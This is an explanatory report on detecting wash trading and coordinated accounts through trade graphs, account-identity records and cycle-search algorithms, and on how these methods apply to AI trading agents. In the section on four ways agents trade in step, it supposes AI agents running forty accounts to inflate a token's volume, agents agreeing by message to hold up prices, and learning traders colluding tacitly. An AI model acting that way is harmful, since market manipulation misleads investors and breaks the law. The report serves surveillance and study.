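# Graph-based surveillance of wash trading and coordinated accounts, and its use on AI trading agents

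## Wash trading, coordinated accounts and AI trading agents

Wash trading is buying and selling the same asset so that the market records a trade while the people behind it keep the same holdings and market risk as before. It is a form of market manipulation, and US law prohibits it. Exchanges and regulators look for it by checking orders and trades, which the industry calls market surveillance. One type of surveillance treats accounts as points in a network and trades as the lines between them, then searches for groups of accounts that seem to act together. The usual target is a person who controls several accounts. In 2026, several retail brokers began to let customers hand an account to software that chooses its own trades. It is not clear whether methods for catching people with several accounts will also catch manipulation by such software, or whether they will wrongly flag software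 that trades legitimately.

### What counts as a wash trade

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Its *Futures Glossary* defines wash trading as making trades, or pretending to, so that purchases and sales seem to have happened, "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position".

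The same trick works with shares. Suppose one person owns two brokerage accounts, A and B. Account A holds 1,000 shares of a small company, and B holds enough cash to buy them. A sells the shares to B at $10, and a minute later B sells them back at $10. The market has recorded two trades and a volume of 2,000 shares, but both accounts hold what they started with, minus trading fees. Fifty such round trips in a day add 100,000 shares, worth $1 million, to the recorded volume, so the stock looks actively traded to anyone who checks only volume.

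CME Group, which runs four US futures exchanges, has a more exact test. Under *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2020), its notice explaining Rule 534, a wash trade requires both a "wash result" and intent. A wash result is a purchase and a sale of the same instrument, at the same or a similar price, for accounts with the same or common beneficial ownership. A beneficial owner is the person or firm that gains or loses from an account, whatever name the account carries. Two companies wholly owned by one parent count as the same owner, and "common" ownership also includes partial stakes. The exchange can infer intent from signs that the parties arranged the trade beforehand, or that they set up their orders in a way they knew, or should have known, would produce a wash result.

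The two accounts don't have to trade with each other. If A sells to an outsider and B then buys the same quantity back at about the same price, the owner's position is again unchanged. CME Group treats this as an indirect wash trade if that was the purpose of the orders. A group of traders can do the same in a short burst of trades.

CME Group's notice predates the current wave of AI agents, but it also covers algorithms. Two algorithms at one firm may trade with each other by accident without breaking the rule if independent groups run them in good faith and neither group knows of the other's orders. If one person or team runs both, and they trade with each other "on more than an incidental basis", the exchange may treat the trades as wash trades, even if nobody told the algorithms to do so. CME Group sets no numerical threshold. It weighs the self-trading against the rest of the algorithm's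 activity and the volume in that instrument, and it recommends software that blocks such matches.

### Why people do it, and what it is easily confused with

Much of the motive for wash trading is that people read volume as a sign of quality. Websites rank crypto exchanges and tokens by volume, so exchanges and token issuers gain by inflating it. Some venues also reward volume directly with lower fees, rebates or free tokens. CME Group, which runs incentive programmes, warns participants that trades between commonly owned accounts will draw extra scrutiny. High volume may also persuade outsiders that other people want an asset that nobody else is buying. In a passage reproduced in USLegal's *Wash Trading Law and Legal Definition*, the US appeals court in *Reddy v. CFTC* (1999) listed manipulating prices, avoiding margin requirements (the deposits that traders must put up against losses) and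 rearranging gains and losses for tax as uses of wash trades.

Pump-and-dump is a different scheme, although it can use wash trades. The organisers buy an asset cheaply, push up its price with hype or coordinated buying, and sell to late buyers. They end up having sold their holdings for a profit, whereas a wash trader ends with the same position they started with. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has observed that pump-and-dump schemes in small listed companies now happen less often at the initial public offering and more often months later. It also suspects that nominee accounts, which one person holds for another's benefit, help to bring these companies to market.

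Market making is lawful, and it is much harder to tell apart from wash trading, for reasons that have to do with how most exchanges match trades. They use an order book, which is a running list of the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell. Everyone can see the prices, but usually not who is behind them. Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that a continuous order book handles each order as it arrives, matching it with the best price first and, at equal prices, with the earliest order first. A wash trader therefore can't choose a counterparty by name. They have to place a sell order from one account and buy from the other before a stranger does, which is easy in a quiet market but risky in a busy one.

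A market maker keeps orders on both sides of the book, such as an offer to buy at $9.99 and another to sell at $10.01. If one stranger sells it 1,000 shares and another buys them, it earns the two-cent difference, or spread, on each share, for a total of $20. It may do this thousands of times a day and end with the position it had in the morning, just like the owner of accounts A and B. But the market maker bears risk between the two trades. If the price drops to $9.50 before the second stranger turns up, it is down $490. It also deals with people who may know more than it does, and in the standard theory that Aldridge reviews, the spread compensates it for this. Fast trading firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s, so a surveillance system that flagged every account with huge volume and no net position would mostly flag these firms.

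### Trades as a graph

The market maker and the wash trader differ in who takes the other side of their trades. A graph keeps this information, which is lost in a table of account totals. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by links. In a trade graph, each node is an account and each link is the trading between two accounts. A link can have a direction, from seller to buyer, and a weight, such as the number of shares.

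Trading among seven accounts can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each account and arrows for the shares that move between them. On the left, a thick arrow runs from A to B and another runs back, each marked 50,000 shares. On the right, thin arrows run to and from the market maker, M, and four other accounts, C, D, E and F. A single arrow also runs from C to E, who traded with each other. No arrow connects the two halves. A and M each receive as many shares as they send, so their daily totals look alike, but the drawing makes them easy to tell apart. A and B form a closed cluster, a group of accounts that trade almost only with one another, while M trades with every other account in its half.

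Real schemes are messier because the owner can use thirty accounts instead of two, pass the shares round a long circle, or mix in some trades with strangers. A more basic limit is that the drawing shows only accounts, so it can't establish common ownership or intent, the two parts of CME Group's test. A and B might be two unrelated people who like trading an obscure stock at the same hour. A suspicious shape gives an investigator a reason to find out who owns the accounts, but it isn't enough to prove wash trading.

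### What an AI trading agent is

Computers have traded for decades, mostly by fixed rules. A programmer might write "buy when the five-day average price rises above the twenty-day average", and the program follows that rule until someone changes it. Anyone can find out why it bought by reading the code.

An AI trading agent chooses its own trades by learning or reasoning. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026), FINRA similarly describes AI agents as systems that plan, decide and act towards a goal without predefined rules or continuous human intervention, and contrasts them with traditional automation. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists "trade execution agents" as one type, which analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out transactions under varying degrees of human oversight.

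Two kinds of AI trading agent matter here. The first is the learning trader, which is trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers let it trade, usually in a simulated market, score it on profit, and adjust it so that profitable behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody specifies the strategy it learns, and its developers may not be able to describe it.

A language-model agent runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Its owner gives it instructions in ordinary words, and it reads news and prices, reasons in text and sends orders through a broker's software. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies and identified four components of such an agent: perception, memory, reasoning and execution. In 80 of the studies, the system issued trades that were tested on past data, in simulation or in a live market. Older machine-learning systems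 in finance typically stopped at a forecast, whereas an agent turns its forecast into an order and uses the result in its next decision. Developers can also train a language-model agent by reinforcement learning, so language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents overlap.

### How far agents have spread by late 2026

Retail brokers have moved fastest to let AI agents trade for customers. On 27 May Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect their own choice of agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. The agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money in it. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public started a similar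 service on 31 March and the crypto exchange Coinbase did so on 11 June.

Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The second figure counts tool calls, including lookups, so it is a poor guide to the number of trades. The company also announced agents inside its own app, with a choice of models from several AI developers and free use of one OpenAI model until the end of the year. Customers approve each trade by default but can turn approval off.

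Robinhood customers held over $250 million in agent accounts by late October, according to the Chinese-language record of the company's earnings call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was still only about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion held on the platform. It is probably too little to move a large company's share price, but it could have a large effect on the prices of thinly traded shares.

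In a letter of 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats put 13 questions about AI trading agents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and asked for answers by 31 July. Most of the questions concern responsibility, such as whether a broker keeps its usual duties when a customer brings an outside agent, and when an agent or its developer would have to register. The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC has evaluated the risk that agents with similar training data or objectives could contribute to herding, volatility or market manipulation. They did not ask how a regulator would tell an agent's orders from a person's. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August.

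Crypto markets had products called trading agents well before brokers did, but most of them did less than the name suggests. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) started from 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label and examined ten prominent investment agents in detail, with data up to November 2025. Only three actively traded pooled money. The other seven gave advice, ran simulations or followed passive strategies such as moving deposits between interest-bearing pools. Four of the ten had public addresses, so anyone could inspect their transactions on the blockchain, but even for these four the researchers could not establish whether software or a human had started a given trade. The sample is small and deliberately varied, so it doesn't give a rate for the whole market, but the difficulty of verifying autonomy from a public ledger is more general.

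In November, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that professional traders at large institutions expect a slower change, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks*, however, reports that institutions have already invested in agents for this work. Both accounts may be right, since a firm can spend heavily on agents long before it lets one trade unsupervised.

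### Four ways for agents to trade in step

Call the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent trades its principal. Several agents can end up trading in a coordinated way, or appearing to, for quite different reasons:

1. One principal runs many agents. A token's issuer opens forty accounts, puts an agent in each and instructs them all to keep the token's volume high.
2. Agents of different principals agree by message. Two funds' agents exchange notes in a shared chat channel and settle on a price below which neither will sell.
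3. Agents coordinate through prices alone. Two learning traders that have no means of communicating each come to keep a wide spread, because whenever one narrowed its spread in the past the other did too, and both earned less.
4. Agents act alike because they share a model. Ten thousand customers give the same language model similar instructions, and after a bad earnings report it sells the same stock for most of them within a minute.

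The forty accounts fit the definition of wash trading most closely, because they have one beneficial owner and trades between them change nobody's position. Agents that agree by message can also break Rule 534 if they arrange trades that cancel out. An agreement to hold up a price is a different kind of collusion and may involve no trades between the two agents. Economists call the third case tacit collusion, which is coordination that keeps profits above the competitive level without any agreement or message. The ten thousand customers have agreed on nothing, and each takes a real loss or gain. The cases can also occur together. If the token issuer's forty agents all ran on the same model as the ten thousand customers' agents, some of their trades would coincide with those of strangers who have no part in the scheme.

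## How market records connect an account to a person

Investigators have to use other records to learn who owns the accounts in a trade graph. In regulated markets, brokers verify each customer's identity, and brokers and exchanges attach identifiers to orders. Most of these identifiers point to a person or a company, and few record anything about any software that made the decision to trade.

### One order in the US stock market

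Suppose Dana owns accounts A and B, each at a different US broker. Customer identification rules that followed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 require each broker to collect her name, date of birth, address and an identification number, usually her Social Security number, and to verify her identity. If she opens an account for a company, a separate Treasury rule requires the broker to identify each individual who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it.

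Dana uses account A to offer 1,000 shares for sale. Her broker reports the order to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in US shares and listed options. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to create it, and they reported it complete in July 2024. Until then, regulators had to piece orders together from several systems, a process that the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes as slow and prone to error. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

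The broker's report includes an identifier for the order and a label for the account, called the Firm Designated ID, which the broker chooses and puts on all orders from that account. When the broker routes the order to an exchange, the exchange files its own report, and FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, links the two reports. It also links every later change, cancellation or trade, and gives the whole chain a single order ID. If account B buys the shares, a regulator can trace the trade back along one chain to A's label and along another to B's.

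Two brokers chose those labels independently, so the labels don't show that A and B have the same owner. A third identifier, the CAT Customer ID, does. As the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) explains, the CAT creates it in two steps, so that it never receives a Social Security number:

1. Each broker puts Dana's number through a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same string of characters. It sends only the string.
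2. An isolated part of the CAT converts the string into a customer ID, which the brokers never see.

Both brokers start from the same Social Security number, so A and B get the same customer ID. The CAT adds this ID to the trading records, which lets a regulator look up all of Dana's trades across brokers and exchanges.

The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out that this method is weak because only a billion Social Security numbers are possible. Someone who obtained the strings could hash every possible number and look for matches. The group asked that the CAT stop keeping the strings in their present form. The exchanges replied that the CAT could then not check whether a customer already had an ID, and would issue a new one with every report. The SEC sided with the exchanges, noting that very few staff can access the database that holds the strings.

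### Names and addresses leave the database

The original plan was for the CAT to hold customers' names as well. The SEC has removed personal details in stages, mainly because a break-in could expose those of millions of investors. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to report Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the requirement to report names, addresses and birth years for people with US tax numbers. Its order of 13 January 2026 extended this to foreign customers and companies, and required the CAT to delete the details it already held. The exchanges expected to save $7 million to $9 million a year, a small amount compared with the CAT's 2026 budget of about $156 million.

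A second order, on 27 March, also removed the number that the SEC gives to large traders and the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard code for companies in financial markets. According to FINRA CAT's *Reference Database Reporting* (2026), the system was to stop storing all these details on 27 July, even if a broker still sent them, and from 7 December it will reject any submission that contains them. The CAT NMS Plan's *Reference Database Industry Member Release Rollout* (2026), a chart from July, gives the same December date.

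Regulators now ask the broker for the name behind an account label. Most such requests go through an older system called electronic blue sheets, which returns the customer's name, address and taxpayer number but covers only completed trades. A regulator who already has a suspect's Social Security number can also enter it to find the matching customer ID.

Opinions differ on how much this weakens surveillance. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that the SEC would be slower to spot manipulation and identify who was responsible. FINRA, which does much of the surveillance itself, said it could oversee the market effectively without collecting every customer's name. The Financial Information Forum supported the change but warned that blue sheets carry neither the account label nor the customer ID, which makes the two systems hard to join. A group of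 exchanges said they work around this by using the customer ID to find the right broker, then giving that broker its own account label.

The loss probably matters little when an investigator already has a suspicious account and needs to know whose it is, but it matters more when no account is under suspicion yet. Suppose Dana puts account B in her brother's name. He has his own Social Security number, so A and B now have different customer IDs. If Dana and her brother live together, regulators could once search the CAT for their shared address, and its query tool treated "Street" and "St." as the same word. Now someone has to suspect both accounts and ask both brokers to find the shared address.

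The large-trader number was similarly useful because it grouped accounts by who made the trading decisions, whereas the customer ID groups them by tax number. A large trader is anyone who trades at least two million shares, or $20 million worth, in a day, or ten times as much in a month. These totals include every account over which that person has investment discretion, directly or through other people they control. The SEC can still request large-trader data from brokers through blue sheets.

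Removing the LEI affected a larger share of foreign entities than US ones. In 2025 the CAT listed about 4.2 million US legal entities as customers, and fewer than 1% of them had an LEI. Among roughly 144,000 foreign entities, about a quarter had one, and three-quarters had neither an LEI nor a US employer tax number. The exchanges say that all of the foreign entities have customer IDs, but matching a foreign company's accounts at two brokers depends on both brokers submitting the same underlying number for it.

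In November the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would report substantially the same trade data, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. Most clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two firms' timestamps for the same moment could differ by up to a tenth of a second. The SEC's April release invited comments on how the CAT generates customer IDs. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, objected that once regulators linked an investor to an ID, they could follow that person's trading indefinitely, with no evidence of wrongdoing.

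### European and futures records

European rules put more customer information in the report itself. Under MiFID II and its companion regulation MiFIR, which took effect in January 2018, an investment firm must report each trade to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590, the report identifies an individual client by national identification code, name and date of birth, and a company by its LEI. If someone else made the decision for the client, such as a relative with a power of attorney, the report identifies that person too.

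Two further fields cover decisions inside the investment firm. One identifies the person or algorithm that chose to buy or sell, and the other identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the order. The firm creates the identifiers for its algorithms. It must give each set of computer code or trading strategy its own identifier, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm.

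The firm fills in the first of these fields only if it was trading for itself or managing the client's money under a discretionary mandate. If a customer connects an outside agent to an ordinary account, as Robinhood now allows in the US, the customer would probably count as the person who decided to trade. The report would then look the same as if the customer had placed the order by hand.

US futures markets keep separate records of who owns an account and who controls it. A 2013 CFTC rule requires brokers to report the owners and controllers of accounts that hold large positions or trade heavily. The threshold for heavy trading was originally 50 contracts in one market in a day. The CFTC defines a controller as a natural person who actually directs the account's trading, and an account can have more than one. If Dana placed the orders for her own futures account and her brother's, the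 reports should name her as controller of both.

CME Group's Rule 576 requires orders on its electronic platform to carry an operator ID. The ID identifies the person who entered a manual order, or the person or team responsible for running an automated system. A separate marker shows whether the order was manual or automated. When two algorithms at one firm trade with each other, the operator IDs help show whether the same team ran both.

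### Merging accounts before drawing the graph

Investigators merge accounts with the same owner before they analyse a trade graph, because merging can change the graph's shape. Suppose Dana owns accounts A and B. A sells 1,000 shares to a third account, C, and C sells 1,000 shares to B. If each account is a separate node, the shares move in a line from A to C to B, and a search for shares that return to their starting point finds nothing. If the investigator combines A and B into one node for Dana, the shares go from Dana to C and back, as in an indirect wash trade.

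Merging also prevents false alarms. If Dana splits a large purchase between her two brokers, accounts A and B buy the same stock within seconds of each other and look like two people acting together. After the merge, they appear as one customer placing one large order in two parts.

Accounts with the same tax number or national identifier are the easiest to merge. Companies are harder to connect because each has its own tax number. If Dana owns three companies, she and they could have four customer IDs, and an investigator needs the ownership records that brokers collected to connect them. Official identifiers don't help when an account is in somebody else's name, so the investigator has to look for other signs, such as shared addresses, phone numbers, bank accounts or login devices. Brokers share most of this information only when a regulator asks for it.

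Investigators can also merge too much. If they treat a bank with two independent trading desks as one node, an innocent trade between the desks looks like the bank trading with itself. It is safer to keep two versions of the graph, one grouped by owner and one by whoever makes the trading decisions.

South Korea recently made this kind of merging part of its routine surveillance. The Korea Exchange used to monitor each account separately because it had no legal authority to use investors' personal information. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Authorities Lay Out Plans to Stamp Out Unfair Trading Activities* (2025), this left far too many targets and made it hard to see when one party was behind several accounts. In October 2025, the government changed the rules to let the exchange link accounts through a pseudonymised version of the resident registration number, a national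 ID (Financial Services Commission, *Government Approves Capital Market Rule Changes*, 2025). The new system was to start on 28 October, after trials with 57 securities firms.

The regulator expected the change to cut the number of surveillance targets by about 39%, an estimate that was already in the July plan, before the trials had finished. The figure measures workload more than accuracy. If 100 accounts are grouped under 61 people, about 1.6 accounts each on average, the exchange has fewer files to check but does not necessarily catch more manipulators. The regulator also expected to identify trades between one person's accounts more quickly, but gave no figure for that.

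### Crypto wallets have no names

Blockchain accounts may have no identity records to merge. A crypto wallet needs only a private key, which is a very large random number, and an address that software calculates from it. Anyone can create a wallet in under a second, offline and for free, without giving a name, and a short program can create a thousand. On a decentralised exchange, where a program on the blockchain carries out the trades, anyone can see which addresses traded, when and how much, but not who controls them.

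Large centralised exchanges such as Coinbase check their customers' identities, but they usually record trades between customers in their own databases, where the public can't see who traded with whom. Outside researchers therefore tend to have detailed trading records without names, and must infer common ownership from behaviour, such as transfers of money between wallets.

| Market | How the records identify the holder | How they identify who decided | Does the regulator's data include names? |
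|---|---|---|---|
| US shares and options | Customer ID derived from a tax number | Customer ID of anyone authorised to give instructions | No, the regulator asks the broker |
| EU markets | National identifier or LEI | Code for a person, or for the investment firm's own algorithm | Yes |
| US futures | Ownership report, for larger accounts | Named controller and operator ID | Yes, for larger accounts |
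| Decentralised crypto exchanges | Wallet address only | No record | No |

### What an algorithm's ID leaves out

Even when an algorithm has an ID, the ID contains little information about an AI trading agent. The European code shows which algorithm a firm attributed a decision to, and it lets a regulator find the firm's other trades with the same code. A futures operator ID leads to the people responsible for an automated system. Both help identify whom to question.

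Neither identifier shows which model an agent uses. Two firms that build agents on the same language model each make up their own code, and the codes have nothing in common. The identifiers also don't show the model's version. A firm may assign a new code when it changes its own software, but a model developer can update the underlying model without any change to the firm's program. The owner's instructions are missing too, although "keep this token's volume high" and "buy when it looks cheap" could make the same model act as a wash trader or an ordinary investor. The code also doesn't show how many copies are running.

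The CAT's customer ID has a similar gap. The CAT defines a customer as an account holder or any other person whose trading instructions the broker may accept. If Dana authorises a human adviser to trade for her, the adviser counts as a customer and has an ID that also appears on other clients' accounts. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so if Dana gives it the same job, its orders would go under her ID, and that ID wouldn't connect them to the orders that the same model places for thousands of other people.

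For most of the history of these systems, that gap mattered little, because a regulator who found the person behind an account had usually found whoever made the decisions, or someone who could name them. Searches for coordinated accounts still assume that every account can be traced to a legally responsible person and that distinct people decide separately. This can be called the identifiable-holder assumption. Its first part lets an investigator merge accounts until each node stands for one person. Its second part makes it suspicious when two nodes keep trading in step and public news doesn't explain it.

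## Finding trades that go round in a circle

One way to find wash trades is to look for trades that cancel out. If shares leave an account, pass through several others and come back in the same quantity, nobody's position has changed. The search requires a record of which accounts traded with each other, but not who owns them, so researchers have used it on crypto markets as well as stock exchanges.

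### Matching orders and closing the loop

*Detecting Wash Trade in Financial Market Using Digraphs and Dynamic Programming* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2015) represents traders as nodes and possible trades as arrows from seller to buyer. Its two-step method analyses incoming orders instead of completed trades because some regulators also punish attempted wash trades.

The first step finds buy and sell orders that seem intended to trade with each other. To keep other traders from filling them, a wash trader usually sends the two orders close together in time, at prices that allow a trade, and for nearly the same quantity. When a large buy order comes in, the program searches recent sell orders for any combination that adds up to about the same number of shares. A buy order for 1,500 shares might match four earlier sell orders that total 1,450. Finding such a combination is a version of the knapsack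 problem, a standard computer science problem about choosing items to fill a bag of fixed size.

The program looks back only as far as the average time an order in that stock takes to trade, weighted by order size. If a wash trader waits longer than that, a stranger will probably take the order. The program also ignores orders smaller than the stock's average order size.

A matched pair is no more than a trade, so the second step checks whether several pairs form a closed loop. In one of the paper's examples, A sells to B at 9:00, and over the next two hours B sells to C, C to D and D back to A. The program writes each trade as the buyer minus the seller and adds them up:

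(B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C) + (A − D) = 0

Each trader bought once and sold once, so the letters cancel. The first three trades look harmless until the fourth closes the loop.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on five days of orders in each of seven heavily traded stocks, three from Nasdaq and four from London. They had no proven wash trades to test on, so they inserted 2,520 invented cases, with one, two or four traders, among the real orders. The program caught every case in which single orders matched one to one. When one order matched several smaller ones, it missed some cases at strict settings but caught nearly all of them once the quantities could differ by 5%. It correctly passed 97% to 100% of normal orders.

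These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers built the fake cases from the same features that the program searches for, so the test couldn't show how well it would detect a scheme that nobody had thought of. A 1% error rate on 100,000 honest orders would also produce 1,000 false alarms. But some of the "normal" orders may not have been honest. In the original data, one client sold 6,600 shares to another and bought 6,606 back two seconds later at the same price. No regulator had reported the trade, but the researchers and the industry experts they consulted found it very suspicious.

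### Counting groups that keep trading in circles

Testing every combination of trades soon becomes impossible, because each extra trade doubles the number of combinations. Thirty trades give more than a billion. In *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, Victor and Weintraud (2021) avoided this by first narrowing the search to accounts that repeatedly traded in circles. They studied 8.9 million trades from 2017 to May 2020 on IDEX and EtherDelta, two early decentralised order-book exchanges on the Ethereum blockchain.

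For each token, they drew an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade and looked for strongly connected components. These are groups of accounts in which the arrows lead from every member to every other member, directly or through others in the group. Each group is as large as this condition allows, so it also captures schemes with several overlapping circles.

Such groups can form by chance, so the program counts how often each one recurs:

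1. It replaces all the trades from one account to another with a single arrow, labelled with the number of trades.
2. It finds every strongly connected component and adds one to that group's count.
3. It subtracts one from every arrow and deletes any arrow that reaches zero.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no arrows remain.

If X sold to Y three times and Y sold to X twice, the group of X and Y gets a count of two, because the arrow from Y to X disappears after the second round.

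Victor and Weintraud kept only groups with a count of at least 100, which were the top 3% on IDEX and the top 1% on EtherDelta. Repetition on this scale is unusual in an order book, where traders don't normally know whose order they are taking. The median account made one trade per trading partner, and 99% of accounts averaged 3.25 or fewer trades per partner.

The next step is volume matching, which means searching for a set of trades after which every participant is back at its starting position. The program takes a group's trades in one token within an hour and checks this condition for each account:

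|amount bought − amount sold| ≤ 1% of the average trade size

The 1% tolerance allows for fees, which can shrink each successive trade, and for traders who vary the amounts to avoid notice. If any account fails, the program removes the last trade and checks again, until fewer than two trades are left. Thirty trades therefore need at most 29 checks. The program then goes through the remaining trades again with one-day and one-week windows.

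Suppose X sells 1,000 tokens to Y, Y sells 996 to Z, and Z sells either 992 or 980 back to X.

| | Z sells 992 | Z sells 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade size | 996 | 992 |
| Largest change allowed | 9.96 | 9.92 |
| Change in X's position | −8 | −20 |
| Change in Y's position | +4 | +4 |
| Change in Z's position | +4 | +16 |
| Result | Wash trades | No match |

In the second case, X and Z are both outside the tolerance. The program drops the last trade and checks the first two alone, but then X has sold 1,000 tokens and bought none back. A tolerance of 2.5% would have caught the circle, though it would also catch more honest traders.

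Removing trades only from the end saves a lot of time, but it can miss real circles. If X makes an unrelated sale to Y at the start of the hour, that sale stays in every check and can stop the later trades from balancing. Victor and Weintraud suggested testing every unbroken run of trades instead, which would take longer.

They found $159 million of wash trading, split fairly evenly between IDEX and EtherDelta. On EtherDelta, $65 million of the $76 million came from accounts trading with themselves, which the exchange could easily have blocked. On IDEX, self-trades were a small part, and just 659 accounts made 213,000 wash trades. Wash trades were only 4% of trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta, but they affected 32% of the tokens on IDEX and 42% on EtherDelta. Almost a tenth of EtherDelta's tokens had practically no trading other than wash trades.

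Victor and Weintraud regard these figures as a lower bound because they chose strict settings. Of the 199 groups on IDEX that passed the repetition test, 193 also had trades that passed volume matching, as did 47 of the 48 on EtherDelta. Repetition alone may therefore be a strong sign of wash trading, although a group that trades thousands of times also has many chances for some of its trades to balance by luck.

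### Following the money behind the accounts

When an account trades with itself, the same party is certainly on both sides. Three accounts trading in a circle could belong to three different people, so researchers often look for a funding link, a transfer of money between the accounts, as evidence of common ownership.

In *A Game of NFTs*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2023) applied this to non-fungible tokens (NFTs), each of which represents a single item, such as a digital picture. They only had to check whether each NFT returned to an earlier owner, because there were no quantities to match. In Ethereum records up to January 2022, they found 905,562 NFTs that had moved in a circle or from an account to itself. Most of these movements had innocent explanations, such as an exchange or a game handling tokens for thousands of users. After the researchers removed such services, other automated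 programs, and circles in which nobody paid, 13,156 NFTs remained.

They then tested each circle for evidence that its accounts were working together, and confirmed 12,413 cases of wash trading. Many cases passed more than one test.

| Test | What it looks for | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Common exit | Money from the accounts goes to one account after the last trade | 10,409 |
| Common funder | One account supplies money to the others before the first trade | 7,839 |
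| Zero-risk position | The group neither gains nor loses money, apart from transaction fees | 3,121 |
| Self-trade | An account sells to itself | 942 |

They added another 17 cases because the same set of accounts had already been caught trading a different NFT.

In more than half of the cases that passed one of the first three tests, the accounts had both a common funder and a common exit. The typical organiser apparently handed out money, ran the trades and took the money back. Another 2,777 cases had only a common exit, perhaps because the organiser sent the starting money through an exchange. An exchange pays many unrelated customers from the same address, so two accounts that both received money from Coinbase aren't necessarily related.

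"Confirmed" here means that a case passed at least one of these tests. Nobody traced the accounts to real people, and some of the tests are fairly easy to pass. One payment between two members of a circle before the first trade counted as a common funder, so two friends who lent each other money and then sold an NFT back and forth could qualify. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026), a study of meme coins on the trading platform Pump.fun, warns against using funding links to detect wash trading, and treats heavy trading, payments in both directions or a shared source of money as insufficient evidence. A funding link strengthens the evidence from a suspicious circle of trades but is weak evidence on its own.

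Prices can also suggest that two accounts share funds. About 97% of the $3.4 billion in wash trading that La Morgia and colleagues found was on LooksRare, a marketplace that rewarded users with its own tokens in proportion to their trading volume. Two accounts there sold one NFT back and forth eight times in less than an hour. Each time, they cut the price by exactly the fees on the previous sale, as if they were reusing the same money. They made about $1.1 million after costs.

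*Beyond the Surface* (Tošić, Hrovatin and Vičič, 2023) flags sales between linked addresses, whether or not the trades form a circle. It groups addresses together if one gave the other an NFT for free, or if a short chain of payments connects them in ether, the coin used to pay fees on Ethereum. It then flags every sale within a group. This method could catch Dana selling an NFT from one of her wallets to another, even if the NFT never came back. It flagged about 25% of the dollar volume in six popular NFT collections and 94% in a seventh, Meebits.

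The main difficulty is deciding how long a chain of payments can be and still suggest coordination, because longer chains connect more strangers. Tošić and colleagues allowed up to four payments. They had no set of proven cases to check this limit against, so they tried different lengths on 1,000 NFTs and chose one that gave results they considered reasonable. Their method merges two groups whenever it finds a link between any of their members, so two people can end up in the same group because each has dealt with the same third person.

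### Faster searches and new markets

Apart from the Pump.fun study, all of this work used data from 2022 or earlier. Work since 2025 has made the search faster and extended it to other kinds of markets.

*Assessing wash trades in large-scale transaction networks* (Zimmball, 2025) presents a program that looks for circles as transactions arrive instead of waiting for a complete dataset. On Meebits trades, it took 3 seconds to find circles that closed within three minutes, compared with 45 seconds for an older program. The comparison was slightly uneven because the older program also counted trades made at the same instant. The new program also processed 1.8 billion Ethereum transactions in under two days, which makes continuous monitoring look practical. But the number of circles depends heavily on the time limit for each one. The Meebits data contained 927 circles with a three-minute limit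 and about 46,600 with a six-hour limit, and the study had no proven cases of wash trading to show which limit was better.

Many decentralised exchanges use automated market makers, where people trade with a shared pool of tokens instead of with each other, so the record shows trades between each account and the pool but no direct arrow from one account to another. *Analysis of Market Manipulation on the Solana Blockchain* (Wiedenmann, 2025) adapted strongly connected components and volume checks to these pools on Solana, a blockchain with very low fees. The thesis found substantial wash trading by a small set of accounts, but it examined only tokens that already looked risky, so the result can't be applied to Solana as a whole.

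Circles may be less useful than other signs for detecting wash trading in meme coins. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) used three tests, and 75% of the wash trading it detected showed up only in the zero-risk test. Only 4% showed up solely because the same addresses were on both sides of nearly all the trading.

Another approach is to refine a list of suspects. *Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks (Complete Version)* (2026) started with NFT accounts flagged by an older program, of which 56% were known wash traders. It then removed accounts until the remaining core had an unusually large flow of money for its size. This raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that are truly manipulative, to 99%. The search also found 15 wash traders that the older program had missed. NFT communities identified the known cases, so these figures depend on the communities' judgement.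 Precision also doesn't account for wash traders left out of the core.

Centralised crypto exchanges keep their account records private, so outsiders still have to rely on indirect signs, such as unusual trade sizes, as *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) explains.

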